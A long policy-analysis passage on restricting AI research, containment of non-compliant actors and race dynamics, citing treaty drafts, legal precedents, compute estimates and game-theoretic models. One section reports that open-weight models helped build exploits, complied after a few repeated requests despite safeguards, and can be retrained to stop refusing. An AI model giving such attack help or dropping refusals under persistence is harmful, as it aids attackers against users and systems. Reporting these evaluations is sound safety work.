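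It may be easier to regulate the model than the activity. Lorica discusses a proposal that developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Such a rule would have to define when a model contributes to the next one, but would not have to define self-improvement, and it could cover every model above a certain capability. Somebody must still set the standard, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard that is even with private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

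A legislature could restrict research into new training methods that make models more capable for the same computation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, counts architectures, optimisers (procedures for adjusting a model's parameters), data curation and training algorithms among the methods for creating frontier models. It leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

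A law restricting research on training methods would cover much of ordinary computer science. The optimisers used for frontier models also train small networks that analyse X-rays, and a more efficient method saves electricity whatever the model is for. Methods for training across many separate sites could help someone evade limits on large data centres, but hospitals use related methods to train a shared model without handing over patients' records. A drafter could limit the rule to general-purpose models, though researchers often test general methods on narrow tasks first.

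A rule could require officials to review papers, code or model parameters on listed subjects before publication. Publication is a definite event, so it would be clear when the rule applied. But reviewers would have to predict what readers could do with a result, and the reviews would delay security researchers reporting flaws and scientists trying to replicate companies' claims. The rule would also not cover unpublished discoveries, and leading developers already withhold their most valuable methods. It would therefore mostly restrict universities and open-weight developers, and might leave the largest companies further ahead.

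### A paper that cuts costs and helps safety

Suppose four university researchers find a way to measure how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. They can train a model of given ability with half the usual computation by discarding the examples that contribute little. Safety researchers can use the same measurements to find and remove the examples that taught a model to deceive. The group rented eight H100s, used about 10^21 FLOP, and had a coding agent run experiments overnight. They want to publish the paper and the code.

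| Rule | Would it cover the paper? |
|---|---|
| Experiments above 10^24 FLOP | No. It would apply only when a developer tried the method at scale |
| Ban on AI research "without human involvement" | Probably not, since the researchers chose the question and judged the results |
| Ban on any use of AI agents in AI research | Yes, along with a large share of current work in the field |
| Limits on methods that "dramatically" cut training costs | Unclear |
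| Review before publication | Yes, if data selection is on the list of subjects |

The unclear case depends on what "dramatically" means. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, halving it equals less than four months of ordinary progress. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it equals nearly eight months. Neither seems dramatic, so a rule that judges each paper separately would allow ten papers that each halved the computation needed. If their gains multiplied, the ten together would cut it about a thousandfold, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what had once taken 10^27.

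An exemption for safety research would not solve the problem when the same measurement provides both a safety tool and a way to make training cheaper. The researchers could honestly claim the exemption, and so could a company that wanted the cheaper training. A reviewer could not publish the safety tool and withhold the training method. The reviewer could release the code only to approved safety researchers, but this would slow progress and reduce scrutiny. Regulating the use of the method in large training runs would allow open publication, but it works only where officials can see and control those runs.

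### The research article of the Scher draft

The fullest attempt to restrict research directly is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would also cap training runs and monitor AI chips. Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence or undermine checks on compliance. It names four kinds:

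- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the computation required
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or below the compute thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which they must prevent. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Each state would set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The article has no exemption for safety research, so the university group's purpose would not protect it.

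Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it unavoidable because a limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve. Their treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

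The reasoning is sound if one accepts that the world must halt progress toward superintelligence for a long time, possibly decades. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or who expects safety research to succeed alongside development, has little reason to accept such a sacrifice. Ginns and colleagues object to relying on a moratorium at all, because it requires a system of verification and agreement from every leading developer in every major jurisdiction, and no such agreement is in sight.

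The draft's wording is also a problem, because a criminal law should let people know beforehand what it forbids, and a researcher often cannot know whether an idea will "significantly" raise capability before trying it. The international office could redraw the categories as the field changed. The earlier *Tentative Draft* went further and let the head of the agency change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. Quick changes would help the law keep up with the technology, but they could make a lawful project an offence within a day.

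Enforcement might fail for small projects, since nobody knows how to find every group with eight chips. Scher replies that most researchers and investors obey the law anyway, and guesses that a prohibition would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it also depends on people doing the research. AI systems are easy to copy and hard to detect, so a few determined people with capable agents could replace many of the researchers who had stopped. However, officials could monitor AI systems closely, and this would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people would.

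Critics also fear that a state able to track and punish researchers would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates this danger, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would concentrate power far more. That comparison again depends on how close superintelligence is.

### Free speech and secrecy in American law

In the United States, a restriction on research would face the strongest legal resistance if it limited publication. The Supreme Court presumes that a prior restraint, an order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

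Computer code has some of the same protection. Until 1996 the government treated encryption software as a defence article, so programmers needed permission to export it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The First Amendment gives less protection to what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order dealt with the program's function. Courts have not settled how this applies to a model's parameters, which no person wrote and few people could read.

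A limit on training runs or on the use of AI agents would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a requirement to get a licence before publishing, because a court could treat it as a rule about conduct rather than speech. A duty to report on internal use is safer still, though companies can challenge compelled disclosures too.

Nuclear weapons are the main case in which Congress restricted information itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data" on making atomic weapons and producing fissionable material, unless officials cleared it for publication. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked the article for about six months, but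 the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional, as Scher and colleagues note.

The Act gave the government lasting control over weapon designs, and secrecy presumably slowed other countries' work. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from wartime spies. The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium was a barrier independent of secrecy. Congress loosened the Act in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors. Conditions for controlling AI research are less favourable, because the basic knowledge is already public and the commercial uses came first.

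### What scientists and funders have restrained

Biologists have tried milder methods to restrict research. In 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California the next year, scientists agreed to resume most of this work under safety precautions but continue to forbid the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US government turned the agreement into guidelines for federally funded laboratories in 1976, and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

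Asilomar achieved what its organisers wanted. Scientists largely kept to the pause, it was short, and the field flourished afterwards. But the scientists were a fairly small community that depended on public grants and had few commercial interests at stake. They could also reduce the danger physically, with measures such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria. AI companies have investors and rivals, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that their containment is less reliable.

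The United States used its control of grants again in October 2014, when it paused funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause also covered work that few people wanted to stop, including attempts to infect mice with MERS so that scientists could test treatments, and officials had to grant exemptions. It gave the government time to design a review process for individual projects, which replaced the pause in December 2017. But the government could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop, and the pause had no effect on foreign ones. Withholding grants would be almost useless against frontier AI developers, who pay for their own research.

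The case of He Jiankui shows how a prohibition can fail and still have an effect. In November 2018 He, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, and scientists around the world had called it irresponsible. Several researchers abroad knew of the project and did not alert the authorities. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

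The rules did not prevent the experiment, but the punishment and the near-universal condemnation made it much less attractive to repeat. This kind of deterrence would be weaker in AI. Another scientist would have needed a clinic, embryos and willing parents to repeat He's experiment, but once someone publishes a better training method, anyone with the necessary chips can use it, even if the author goes to prison.

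## Who could build dangerous systems outside the rules?

Any state can become a non-compliant jurisdiction, including the one that hosts the leading developers. If other governments agreed on limits and the United States declined to join, it would be by far the most capable outsider. How much an outsider matters depends on its access to the chips, electricity, skilled staff, training methods and money that a frontier model requires.

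### What a frontier training run takes

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of that size would occupy about 116,000 of them for 100 days.

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $100,000 per 10^23 FLOP, the bottom of that range, Grok 4 would have cost about $500 million to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and would have cost about $6 million. These estimates exclude salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments.

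If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run today would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and cost roughly $5 billion, or less if newer chips do more work per dollar. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that GPT-4 needed about 25,000 chips and that experts think a run could need millions of chips by 2030.

### The United States

In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. More recently, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimates use different methods, so they do not show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its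 Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is hard to observe.

Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The United States also has the leading developers, with their staff and unpublished methods, so it could stay outside an agreement and continue its work without pausing.

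Even the United States depends on foreign chipmaking. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). Losing that supply would slow future growth, but American developers could keep training with the chips they already have.

### China

China has strong developers and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Its main weakness is chips. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would give the same computing power). If China has a tenth of that, it has about 1.7 million, nearly 15 times what a training run like Grok 4's requires, but many companies share those chips and use much of their capacity to serve customers.

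Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. It has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. At half its peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about five months, but a run ten times larger would take nearly four years. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site.

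Horinger would probably be slower than this in practice. Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

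China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But China also gets computing power in other ways, including smuggling, and as of April 2026 American export rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent it abroad. National shares of computing power therefore understate what Chinese developers can use.

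China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but investors will fund them well beyond their sales. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by July 2026, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### How far behind the followers are

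Most estimates of the gap measure the time between the release of an open-weight or Chinese model and the release of the earliest closed or American model that scored as well. Since the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, estimates of the open–closed gap and the US–China gap largely measure the same thing.

The estimates differ mainly in the tests they use. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used a public index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from many results. The chance that a model solves a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. Some of CAISI's tests are not public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking skills using 70 short tasks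 and simulated company networks that a model had to break into by itself. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index of many benchmarks | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
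| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined index of hacking skills | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The longer estimates deserve somewhat more weight, because developers can tune a model to a public test but not to one they have never seen. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, while CAISI, which had committed to its own set of tests beforehand, found a gap of eight months. The private results may exaggerate the gap a little, since some evaluators run open-weight models through outside hosting companies whose technical faults can lower the scores.

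Moonshot's recent models are the best evidence for a smaller gap. Kimi K3, released in July, beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the model's hacking skills well below the frontier. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). But in Moonshot's own comparison, it trailed Astra by 30 points on a test of scientific computing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched the hacking skills of a closed model released four months earlier.

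A gap of roughly four to eight months therefore seems most likely, though it varies widely between skills. This estimate covers only released models, so the gap to the leaders' unreleased models is longer. It also doesn't show how well the followers would do on their own. An American official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Distillation can keep a company close behind a leader but can't put it ahead.

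### Falling costs and growing budgets

The leaders' spending and the falling cost of training have different effects on the set of capable actors. Suppose a follower has a fraction f of the leader's training compute, its methods are equally good, and both budgets grow at the same rate. Its lag in years is then:

lag = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year, through both larger training runs and more efficient methods. If runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, g is 50. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about seven months behind, which is close to the measured gaps, and a follower with a hundredth would be 14 months behind.

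If the follower's budget stopped growing, it would go from a tenth of the leaders' budget to 1/250 in two years, and the follower's lag would grow to about 17 months. Its models would still improve, because better methods would multiply its effective compute by ten each year. A country can therefore fall further behind the leaders while getting closer to a fixed level of danger.

For example, a capability that costs $500 million to train today would cost $500,000 in three years if costs fell tenfold a year, and about $19 million if they fell threefold. A rich state could afford $500 million, a medium-sized company $19 million, and many private groups $500,000. One sign that costs are already falling is that Kimi K2.5, released about six months after Grok 4, slightly outscored it with roughly an eightieth of the training compute, on Epoch AI's figures. However, the compute figure for Grok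 4 is speculative, and distillation may have helped Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

The leading AI companies cannot grow faster than everyone else forever. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, while OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world total. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Followers might then find it easier to keep up, if they could buy chips at all.

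### Middle powers and the Gulf states

The EU's 5% share comes to about 850,000 H100-equivalents, several times what Grok 4's training required. But these chips belong to many owners in many countries, and no European government can simply direct them all to one project. The Paris Peace Forum memo argues that middle powers could build competitive models by pooling their resources, including more than €20 billion of planned European computing centres, but warns that "the window is closing".

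The memo's evidence on staff is weaker than it looks, because its count of 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers covers anyone who comes from or works in a country other than the United States and China. That would include a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years. A joint project would have to persuade such people to move, and its members would have to agree on who controls the model. The EU is also unlikely to work outside the rules, because it already has the broadest rules on frontier AI.

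Gulf states have money and energy, and will soon have much more computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts in the largest planned projects outside the United States, Europe and China, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031. Many of these projects may be delayed or never built. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment.

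A state doesn't control a data centre just because it is on the state's territory. The United States allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy advanced Nvidia chips only if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Middle East Institute. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, has said that approved American companies must operate such centres, PC Gamer reported. A Gulf government could seize the buildings, but it would lose access to further chips and probably lose many of the engineers.

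It would also need people who know how to train a frontier model. In 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi built their reasoning model, K2 Think, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This was a sensible way to save money, but it left the hardest stage of the work to Alibaba.

### Groups that start from open-weight models

A criminal group cannot train a frontier model, but it can download one that is several months old. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fill the memory of about 38 H100s, which a group can rent. Smaller models need much less memory, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

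Using these models is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected targets. In a more realistic test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

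Safeguards do little to prevent this. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's ten tests of attack development, and DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests but complied after a few more attempts. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also retrain it to stop refusing. These groups still depend on developers that publish their models. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing theirs, the groups could keep modifying the last release but would fall steadily further behind.

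### Would AI companies leave?

AI companies have often withheld products because of regulation, or threatened to. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored it about a month later with new privacy controls. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months later than elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new models that could process images, mainly because of uncertainty about data protection law.

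These companies withheld products from customers but did not move their laboratories. There seems to be no clear case of a frontier developer moving its main research to another country to escape AI regulation. In 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The milder SB 53 is now in force, and the state's leading developers have stayed. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, did move from China to Singapore in 2025, but apparently for easier access to American investment and technology.

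This record is reassuring only about mild rules. Publishing a safety framework costs a company far less than moving thousands of people, so unsurprisingly no company moved. A cap on training could destroy a leading developer's whole business, and no government has yet tested how companies would respond to one.

AI companies that wanted to escape the rules by moving abroad would still face several obstacles. Their researchers live mainly around San Francisco and London, and many would rather join a competitor than move to a distant country. Moving also does not free a company from rules that apply wherever it sells its models. Most importantly, a developer needs a host with electricity and well over 100,000 available chips, and few places outside the United States have both. The United States could use export controls to block many of the alternatives.

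Moving between American states is much easier. xAI built Colossus 2 in Tennessee, far from its researchers in California, so a company could easily avoid a state rule that applied only to training within that state.

### Who could do it soonest

The ranking below gives rough judgements of how soon each actor could match today's best models without new foreign chips, another developer's parameters or distillation. Catching up with the frontier as it advances would take longer.

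| Rank | Actor | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | None | None in the short term |
| 2 | China | 1 to 2 years | Too few chips, and weak software for domestic ones |
| 3 | A leading American firm that moves abroad | 1 to 3 years | Finding a host with enough chips |
| 4 | A coalition of middle powers | 2 to 4 years | Political agreement and experienced staff |
| 5 | A Gulf state alone | 3 to 5 years | Staff, and American control of the chips |
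| 6 | A group using open-weight models | Probably longer than 5 years | Almost everything except the downloaded model |

The estimate for China assumes that the country would use a tenth of its current chips for one run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take almost two years today. If efficiency improved threefold over the next year, the same result would take seven to eight months. With a tenfold improvement, it would take about ten weeks. China would need longer if it had only domestic chips.

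The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly certain, but the order of third, fourth and fifth place depends on political decisions that nobody can predict well. Stealing a model would change the ranking at once, because any of these actors could run a stolen model long before it could train one. A training method that needed few chips would also change it at once, because computing power accounts for most of the United States' lead over everyone else.

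## Do outsiders make rules at home pointless?

Suppose the United States restrains its developers and China does not. Chinese developers still build the dangerous system, perhaps some months later than an American company would have. They may be less careful, and the United States no longer has the lead that might have let it set standards, defend itself or bargain. If so, restraint puts the careful country at a serious disadvantage and leaves the danger the same or greater. The same reasoning applies to a company that slows down while its competitors continue.

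### Who makes the argument

McGinnis (2010), a law professor, made an early version of this argument in *Accelerating AI*. McGinnis argued that computing matters so much to military power that nobody could regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth". If the United States gave the technology up, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. A treaty would not help, because AI research "can be done in a garage" and inspectors could never verify that it had stopped. This is still true of small experiments, but frontier training runs cannot be done in a garage. McGinnis wanted the government to fund "friendly AI" instead, through grants reviewed by scientists, as in medicine. A friendly system with a head start might help guard against dangerous ones. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* adds that malevolent AI is more likely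 to come from less free societies, where researchers face less criticism.

President Trump made the argument on 13 September 2026 when he said "whoever wins with AI wins". According to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), Trump worried about ceding America's edge over China and thought winning would itself help with the risks. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had just asked the industry to slow down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismiss such concerns as overblown or self-serving.

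Some company leaders accept both the danger and the objection. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing AI so that they can shape the rules for it. Companies reason the same way about each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. An Anthropic report summarised by Fudan University similarly concluded that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims.

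McGinnis and Trump think people exaggerate the dangers. If they are right, strict rules would be a mistake even if every country adopted them, so it hardly matters whether some countries stay out. The race objection adds to the case against strict rules only for people who, like Amodei, think that the danger is real and that it matters who develops advanced AI first.

### A model of cutting corners

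*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

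A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

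s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
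| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is usually more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know each other's capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes the race safer. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

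In the model, a lead also gives a team room for caution. If everyone's capability is public and the best team is ahead by Δ, it can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/e, where e is enmity, before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to undercut it. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half. Objectors can fairly point out that a country without a lead has no such room. But a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses it for caution. Enmity matters as much as the lead, which is one reason *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study promises to share extreme profits.

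### Models in which restraint can pay

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, and that only the winner's system matters. Later models change these assumptions, and some of those models give a worse outlook.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), a participant who ignores safety moves faster but risks losing its own winnings, so a large enough risk gives it a selfish reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a disaster that harms everyone does not affect the decision to race. A state that expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway will suffer the disaster whether it waits or not. If the disaster becomes ten times worse, both options become worse by the same amount. The argument is correct if holding back does nothing to make a disaster less likely, but that is a strong assumption.

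*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two equally capable countries. Keeping a moratorium is better for both if W, the size of the winner's advantage, is below 0.3. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W. If both countries keep the moratorium, each has an even chance of eventually winning, which is worth 1 − W/2. Racing lowers safety to 0.85, so a country that broke the moratorium would get only 0.85 even if it was certain to win.

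The same payoffs count against pausing alone. If the rival races regardless, a country that also races gets 0.85 × (1 − W/2), while one that pauses and loses gets 0.85 × (1 − W), which is always less. In this model, self-interest can justify only a joint moratorium, and perhaps not even that if the winner takes nearly everything (W close to 1).

Developers can also watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Under "pacing", a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader stops when its capability is a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, then waits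 until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both favour pacing. The two firms together do better by pacing once the yearly hazard exceeds (1 − g) × (α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers it. This threshold is the extra profit growth they get from racing together. If α − β is 6% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the threshold is 3% a year. A firm may still race above the threshold, because racing alone also takes profit from its rival.

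Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, since a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals' capabilities was dangerous. But firms in the newer model can respond to what they learn, so each knows that the other will soon react if it speeds up. Real developers release new models every few months and follow each other closely, so the newer model seems more realistic on this point. Its result supports rules that make developers report on models they are still using only internally. However, the model has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety progress.

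### A calculation with invented numbers

The objection depends on comparing how much safer a rule makes domestic developers with how much it reduces their chance of being first. The figures here are invented to illustrate that comparison.

Suppose a domestic developer is first with probability 0.9 and then causes a catastrophe with probability 0.20. If an outsider is first, the probability of catastrophe is 0.30. The total risk is

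0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21

A rule cuts the domestic figure to 0.05, but slows domestic developers so much that their chance of being first drops to 0.7. The total is then

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125

The rule makes an outsider three times as likely to win but still removes two-fifths of the risk. It stops reducing the risk only if the chance that a domestic developer wins falls below 0.36.

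With a weaker rule, a smaller drop in the domestic developer's chance of being first is enough to raise the total risk. If a reporting duty cuts the domestic figure only from 0.20 to 0.19, the total risk rises once that chance falls below about 0.82. A reporting duty is unlikely to lower the chance that far. If it lowered the chance from 0.9 to 0.89, the total risk would fall slightly, to 0.202. A unilateral halt guarantees that the outsider is first and raises the risk to 0.30.

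The result also depends on how dangerous the outsider is. The strong rule would backfire if the probability of catastrophe from the outsider's system were above 0.725. Someone who thinks a Chinese system would almost certainly end in catastrophe, while an American one probably wouldn't, should therefore oppose any rule that gives up this much of the lead.

The analysis so far has counted only the risk from the first system. That could be right if the first superintelligence gave its owner control over everything that followed, but it is wrong for a danger such as help with biological weapons, where each new system adds its own risk. The table shows how the totals change if both sides eventually build a system, except under a halt, when only the outsider builds one.

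| Assumption | No rule | Strong rule | Permanent domestic halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first system matters | 0.21 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Both systems matter, independently | 0.44 | 0.335 | 0.30 |
| Both matter, but a safe domestic system that comes first halves the outsider's risk | 0.332 | 0.235 | 0.30 |

The strong rule does better than no rule in every row. The halt is the worst choice in the first row and the best in the second. In the third, which is close to McGinnis's hope for friendly AI, the halt does slightly better than no rule but clearly worse than the strong rule. The case for halting alone therefore depends on whether being first with a safe system would protect people from later, less safe ones, which nobody knows.

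The calculation also assumes that the outsider's behaviour stays the same. An outsider that saw a chance to win might take more risks, but its figure would have to rise from 0.30 to above 0.58 to cancel the benefit of the strong rule. It might instead feel less pressure, and if its figure fell to 0.20, the total risk would be 0.095.

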